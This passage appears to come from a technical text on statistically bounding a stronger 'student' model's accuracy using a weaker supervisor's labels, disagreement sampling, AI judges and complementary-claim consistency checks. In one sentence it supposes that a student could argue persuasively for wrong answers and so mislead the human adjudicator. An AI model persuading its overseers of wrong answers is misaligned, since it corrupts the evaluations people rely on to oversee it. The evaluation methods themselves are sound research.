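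Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, evaluated classifiers trained on weak labels, which are cheap, fallible labels from keyword rules, crowd workers or other models. They grouped examples by their combination of weak labels. Suppose 90% of the comments in the group that every rule labels as spam are actually spam, and the classifier labels 95% of the group as spam. The classifier is then right on 85% to 95% of the group, the same interval as for a supervisor with *a* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.05. For more than two classes, they find the limits by convex optimisation.

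They calculated the share of each true class within each group from true labels, or estimated it with Snorkel, a program that uses how the weak labels agree and differ.

| Dataset | Shares within groups from | Bounds on accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 classes | true labels | 0.46 to 0.95 | 0.80 |
| AG News, 4 classes | Snorkel | 0.42 to 0.90 | 0.76 |
| SemEval, 9 classes | true labels | 0.54 to 0.78 | 0.72 |
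| SemEval, 9 classes | Snorkel | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.56 |

All four intervals contain the measured accuracy, but the two for AG News cover almost half the scale. An interval's width depends on how well the weak labels separate the true classes. For a set of YouTube comments, Maia Polo and colleagues first used weak labels from three prompts to a Llama 2 model, and the bounds gave little information about the classifier. Adding five of the dataset's best weak labels narrowed the bounds and moved them up, while adding labels unrelated to the truth did not help.

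Bounds can also help choose between classifiers. On a dataset of commercials, choosing by the lower bound gave an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96, compared with 0.91 when choosing with 100 true labels. On three text datasets, the two methods did about equally well.

### Labelling only the disagreements

True answers to a few questions can settle what grouping leaves open. On a yes/no test, let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the student is right. The corrected items are then *qd* and the lost items (1 − *q*)*d*, so the student's lead over its supervisor is

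*s* − *a* = *d*(2*q* − 1)

When the student and supervisor agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those questions don't affect the student's lead. An expert therefore needs to answer only a random sample of the disagreements to estimate it. In the running example, if the student is right in 150 of the 200 disagreements, *q* is 0.75, the lead is 0.1 and the student's accuracy is 0.8.

To certify the student, the observer has to rule out that *q* is one half or less. The sign test does this by asking how often a fair coin would favour the student as strongly as the labels do. With 23 labelled disagreements, the student passes if it wins at least 16, which would happen 4.7% of the time if each win were a coin flip. A student with *q* = 0.75 passes 80% of the time. For a one-sided error rate of 5% and the same 80% chance of success, the number of labels needed is approximately

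*n* = ((0.82 + 0.84√(*q*(1 − *q*)))/(*q* − 0.5))²

This gives about 150 labels for *q* = 0.6 and 620 for *q* = 0.55. In the running example, those students would have accuracies of 0.74 and 0.72, so proving a small lead takes many labels. A test of 1,000 questions with 200 disagreements could not supply 620 labels, so the observer would need more questions.

Labelling questions at random would take five times as many labels in this example, because only one question in five is a disagreement. Researchers usually compare two classifiers on the same labelled items with McNemar's test, which also ignores the items both get right or both get wrong. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that small test sets can reliably reveal only large improvements. It calculates the chance of detecting a real difference from the size of the test set, the difference in accuracy and how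 often the models are both right or both wrong.

With three or more possible answers, the expert will sometimes find that both the supervisor and the student are wrong. These split errors don't affect the lead, so they are left out of the sign test. If they make up 40% of the disagreements, the expert has to label about 38 to get 23 usable ones.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports such a check on 46 items from a dataset about the minimum wage, all of which GPT-4o and o3-mini had labeled differently from the human annotators. Many of the models' supposed errors were the annotators' errors, and in a few cases both were wrong. After the review, the researchers put the accuracy of GPT-4o at 91% and that of o3-mini at 87.5%. They did not check the items on which models and annotators agreed, and could only speculate that shared errors there were rare. Any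 such errors would lower the models' and the annotators' accuracy equally, so the difference between them would not change.

With more than two models, the observer can rank items by how much the models disagree. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) directs experts' time using a score that is 0 if all models choose the same label and 1 if they all choose different ones. The score measures only disagreement, so someone still has to decide which label is right.

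### Adjudicators who make mistakes

Suppose the adjudicator picks the right side in a share *r* of disagreements, whichever side that is. The share it awards to the student, *q*′, then satisfies

2*q*′ − 1 = (2*r* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

If *r* = 0.8, the student's apparent lead is 60% of its real lead. The adjudicator still favours the better party on average, but the test needs about 67 labels instead of 23 for *q* = 0.75, and about 430 instead of 150 for *q* = 0.6.

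An adjudicator who makes more mistakes in one party's favour can reverse the verdict. Let *r*₁ be the share of the student's wins that the adjudicator recognises and *r*₀ the share of the supervisor's wins. Then

*q*′ = *r*₁*q* + (1 − *r*₀)(1 − *q*)

With *r*₁ = 0.9, *r*₀ = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, the adjudicator sides with the student in 60% of disagreements. In the running example, the student's accuracy then appears to be 0.74, but it is actually 0.66, below the supervisor's 0.7. More labels would make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that, with AI judges, comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because the assumptions used to correct the judge may hold for one model but not the other.

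If the observer knows both rates, solving the equation for *q* removes the bias. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes as a long-standing approach to noisy measurements. If the observer knows only minimum values for *r*₀ and *r*₁, a result by Chen and colleagues gives sharp limits on *q*:

(*q*′ + *r*₀ − 1)/*r*₀ ≤ *q* ≤ *q*′/*r*₁

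The limits also cannot go below 0 or above 1. If both minimums are 0.8 and the adjudicator sides with the student in 65% of the disagreements, *q* is between 0.56 and 0.81. The student's accuracy in the running example is then between 0.725 and 0.825, so it is more accurate than its supervisor. If the minimum for *r*₀ were 0.7, the lower limit on *q* would be one half, which is too low to establish that the student is more accurate.

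The minimums usually come from a sample of questions whose true answers are known. Chen and colleagues recommend using the lower confidence limits from that sample and keeping the sample separate from the data used to calculate the observed rates. An adjudicator who recognises 40 of 50 wins by the supervisor has an estimated *r*₀ of 0.8, but the lower limit is about 0.7.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study when labels from an AI judge are worth adding to a small set of human labels. Their test uses the human labels to estimate how often the judge flags real failures and how often it flags good answers. The test then adjusts the pass mark for the judge's labels and makes that mark stricter to allow for uncertainty in the two estimates.

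To apply Feng and colleagues' method here, we can count a disagreement that the student loses as a failure and require a failure rate below one half. For a student with *q* = 0.75 and a judge equally reliable about both parties, their formula implies that the judge must be right on more than 90% of disagreements for this test to be stronger than one using the human labels alone, even if the judge labels unlimited items. In their experiments, prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's labels without modelling its errors, usually had a better chance than their method of certifying a good model.

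### Finding a better judge than the supervisor

If the supervisor is the best judge available, it is unclear who could settle its disagreements with the student. Asking the supervisor the same questions again would produce the same answers, so the student would lose every disagreement. The supervisor has to judge the disagreements more accurately than it judged the original questions.

One way is to spend more effort on each question. In the running example, only 200 of the 1,000 questions need a second look, so a second round as long as the first would allow five times as much time per question.

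The supervisor could also look at both answers and the reasons for them. *When Models Disagree* (2026) tried a related procedure on 40 public comments. An annotator first labelled each comment, then saw four language models' labels for it, with a quotation from the comment as evidence for each concept. The annotator could keep the first label, choose one of the models' labels or write a new one. These labels are interpretations, so a changed label isn't necessarily more accurate. A student that argues persuasively for wrong answers could also lower *r*₀, the rate the certificate depends on.

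Some disagreements can be settled without relying on anyone's judgment, for example by running a program against a test or waiting for the outcome of a forecast. The student may do better on these disagreements than on the rest, and the observer can allow for this by counting every unresolved disagreement as a loss for the student. If 120 of the 200 disagreements can be resolved and the student wins 105 of them, it is more accurate than the supervisor even if it loses all 80 unresolved ones.

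Another AI model could also judge the disagreements, but the error correlations reported earlier suggest that it would often make the same mistakes as the student. It would then mark the student correct in disagreements where the supervisor was right.

### Contradictory answers

Labelled disagreements give no information about errors that the student and supervisor share. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of these errors without true answers by pairing each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. One such pair is "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept both claims share an error, even if the observer cannot tell which claim is false. Gorbett and colleagues call the share of pairs where this happens the consistency floor.

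They prove that this is the best possible lower limit on how often both models accept the false claim. The proof considers each pair separately:

1. If both models accept both claims, they share an error whichever claim is false.
2. If there is exactly one claim that both accept, that claim may be true or false, so they may or may not share an error.
3. If there is no claim that both accept, they cannot both have accepted the false one.

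The shared errors of the first kind make up the floor, since they are all that remain when every pair of the second kind gets its more favourable answer key. Giving those pairs the less favourable key produces the upper limit, which is the share of pairs in which both models accept a common claim. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, this limit was usually far above the real rate.

These rates are shares of pairs, and each pair contains two questions. A floor of *F* therefore certifies shared errors on *F*/2 of all questions. On a yes/no test, shared errors make up 1 − *a* − *v* of the questions, so *v* is at most 1 − *a* − *F*/2. Putting this into *s* = *a* − *d* + 2*v* gives

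*s* ≤ 2 − *a* − *d* − *F*

A known minimum number of errors shared by the student and supervisor can lower the upper bound on the student's accuracy but never raises the lower bound. At the lower bound, the student corrects as few of the supervisor's errors as possible and so shares as many as possible. A minimum on shared errors does not rule this out.

Suppose the running example consists of 500 complementary pairs. The values of *a* and *d* already imply at least 100 shared errors, so the floor adds something only if the supervisor and student both accept both claims in more than 100 pairs. If they do so in 130 pairs, the student has corrected at most 170 errors and is right on at most 840 questions instead of 900. If they do so in more than 200 pairs, the student must be less accurate than its supervisor.

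The observer can also count toward the floor any pair in which both parties reject both claims, since both are then wrong about the true one. If one party accepts both claims and the other rejects both, the pair contains exactly one corrected item and one lost item, so it can raise the bottom of the interval without adding to the student's lead.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the floor on four datasets. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one text implies another, the median pair of models jointly accepted both claims in 20.6% of the pairs of complementary claims, and jointly accepted the false claim in 32.9%. These rates equal 10.3% and 16.5% of all questions. A certified rate of 10.3% would lower the top of the running example's interval only from 0.9 to 0.894.

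Across the four datasets, the floor caught 71% to 98% of the false claims that both models accepted, partly because the models tended to answer yes. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models to answer yes only as often as probes trained on their internal activations did, the floor caught 30% to 78%.

Most of the remaining errors can be consistent. If both models accept the claim that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and reject the claim that it is smaller, they are wrong about both claims without contradicting themselves. With one kind of probe, trained on both claims in each pair, such errors made up 73% of the joint acceptances of false claims on the BoolQ dataset, and the floor accounted for only 5%. A student trained to be consistent could therefore have a floor close to zero and still share many errors with its supervisor.

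In *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation*, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2021) prove a similar one-sided result for groups of items that must have the same label, such as files from one malware family. If a classifier gives seven files in such a group one label and three another, it is right on at most seven of the ten. Adding up these maximums across groups gives an upper limit on its accuracy. The lower limit is zero, because the classifier may have labeled every file wrong. Joyce and colleagues also allow for mistakes in the groups by adding the largest plausible share of misplaced items to the upper limit. Complementary pairs need a similar allowance, since a badly written pair may contain two true claims or two false ones.

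To find the consistent errors, someone has to label questions on which the models agree. Gorbett and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed per error found by ranking the agreed claims according to the probes' uncertainty. Among the least certain 10%, about 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% of agreed claims overall.

### Sampling error

So far *a* and *d* have been exact. Suppose instead that the supervisor was right on 140 of 200 audited questions, and that the student disagreed with it on 200 of 1,000 others. The estimates are still 0.7 and 0.2, but they have standard errors of 0.032 and 0.013.

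The simplest method is to calculate a 97.5% confidence interval for each number. The probability that both intervals contain the true values is then at least 95%. The intervals are 0.63 to 0.77 for *a* and 0.17 to 0.23 for *d*, so the student's accuracy could be as low as 0.40 or as high as 1.

Further measurements can reduce the uncertainty in the two ends, *a* − *d* and *a* + *d*. If the samples are independent, each end has a standard error of 0.035.

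| Method | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| No allowance for sampling error | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Separate limits on *a* and *d* | 0.40 to 1.00 |
| 1.96 standard errors beyond each end | 0.43 to 0.97 |
| Imbens–Manski | 0.44 to 0.96 |

The 1.96 method covers the whole identified interval with 95% probability. In 2004, Guido Imbens and Charles Manski proposed covering only the true value, here the student's accuracy, wherever it lies in that interval. The interval here is wide compared with the sampling error, so if the true accuracy is near one end, in practice only an error at that end can make the confidence interval miss it. Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors, as in a one-sided test, is therefore enough.

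As Molinari explains, this reasoning fails when the identified interval is very short. A student that almost never disagrees with its supervisor has an interval close to a single point, and the sample estimate of that point can be too high or too low. With a margin of 1.645 standard errors, coverage would drop to about 90%. The Imbens–Manski method therefore raises the multiplier towards 1.96 as the interval shrinks.

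*A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) also requires well-behaved estimates of both ends, which are unlikely when an end is the smallest or largest of several limits. The upper end here is the smaller of *a* + *d* and 2 − *a* − *d*, so the condition is doubtful when *a* + *d* is close to 1, and separate limits on *a* and *d* are then safer. In the example, *a* + *d* is nearly three standard errors below 1.

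Collecting more unlabelled questions hardly helps. A million of them would narrow the last interval to 0.45 to 0.95, while auditing 2,000 questions instead of 200 would narrow it to 0.47 to 0.93. No amount of either can make it narrower than 0.5 to 0.9. If the 200 audited questions and their answers still exist, testing the student on them is better. The student and supervisor would disagree on about 40, which is more than enough for the sign test if the student is right and the supervisor wrong on three quarters of them.

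### Judges with bounded error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from an AI judge. The method jointly estimates the model's failure rate, the share of failures the judge flags, and the share of good answers the judge flags. It chooses the values that make all the labels most likely, while keeping the judge's two rates within limits. By default, these limits are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled sample.

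This reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Shen and colleagues also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated each group's failure rate separately, which reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few human labels.

In their experiment on toxic comments, the judge's disagreement with a classifier was a noisy sign that the classifier was wrong. A supervisor's disagreement with a student can be used in the same way. On a yes/no test, it flags *u*/(1 − *s*) of the student's wrong answers and *v*/*s* of its right ones. These rates depend on how the two parties' errors overlap, so the supervisor's accuracy, *a*, does not determine them. Measuring them requires true answers to questions that the student has also answered.

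For a student with 800 right answers in the running example, the supervisor flags 50 of the 200 wrong answers (25%) and 150 of the 800 right ones (19%). Because it flags right and wrong answers almost equally often, its flags are nearly useless for estimating the student's accuracy. By Shen and colleagues' formula for their method without limits, adding flags to human labels would reduce the variance of the estimate by at most 0.4%, however many flags were added. Human labels on the disagreements are much more informative about the student's lead.

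### Audits of easier questions

Confidence intervals do not help if the supervisor has become less accurate since the audit, or if the new questions are harder. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy was 0.9 in the audit, and the student now disagrees with it on 300 of 1,000 yes/no questions. With *a* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.3, the student must be less accurate than the supervisor. But if the supervisor is right on only 700 of the new questions, all 300 disagreements could be its mistakes, and the student could be right on every question.

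Measuring the supervisor's accuracy separately on each group of questions can correct the bounds for a change in the mix of questions. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and the audit contained four easy questions for every hard one. The supervisor's audited accuracy is then 0.7. If 60% of the new questions are hard, its accuracy on them is 0.5, and with *d* = 0.2 the student's accuracy lies between 0.3 and 0.7 instead of between 0.5 and 0.9. The correction works only if the observer can tell which new questions are hard and the supervisor's accuracy within each group has not changed.

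Maia Polo and colleagues prove that their bounds move by at most a constant times the largest error in the assumed shares of true classes within groups. In the yes/no interval used here, an error in *a* moves each end by at most the size of the error.

Shen and colleagues show that fixing the judge's error rates at wrong values biases the estimated failure rate, however much data they collect. With enough data, the method that sets no limits on those error rates becomes more accurate. The rate at which the judge flags good answers matters most when failures are rare. If the model fails 10% of the time, a small error in that rate causes nine times as much bias as an equal error in the share of failures the judge flags.

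Labels from other datasets are a poor replacement for labels from the current one. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that two probes both accepted. With one kind of probe, the detector's average score (0.5 is chance) was 0.82 on new claims from the same dataset, but only about 0.65 on datasets it had not seen.

Contradictions in the supervisor's verdicts can show that an audit of its accuracy is out of date. If the supervisor gives the same verdict on both claims in 70% of complementary pairs, it is wrong on at least 35% of the questions, so its accuracy can no longer be the 0.7 measured in the audit.

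Labelling the disagreements avoids the problem when comparing the student with its supervisor, because the student's lead can be calculated without *a*. A student that wins 150 of 200 disagreements on a 1,000-question test is right on 100 more questions than its supervisor, whether the supervisor is right on 500 or 700. Determining whether the student is right on 600 or 800 still requires a current value of *a*.
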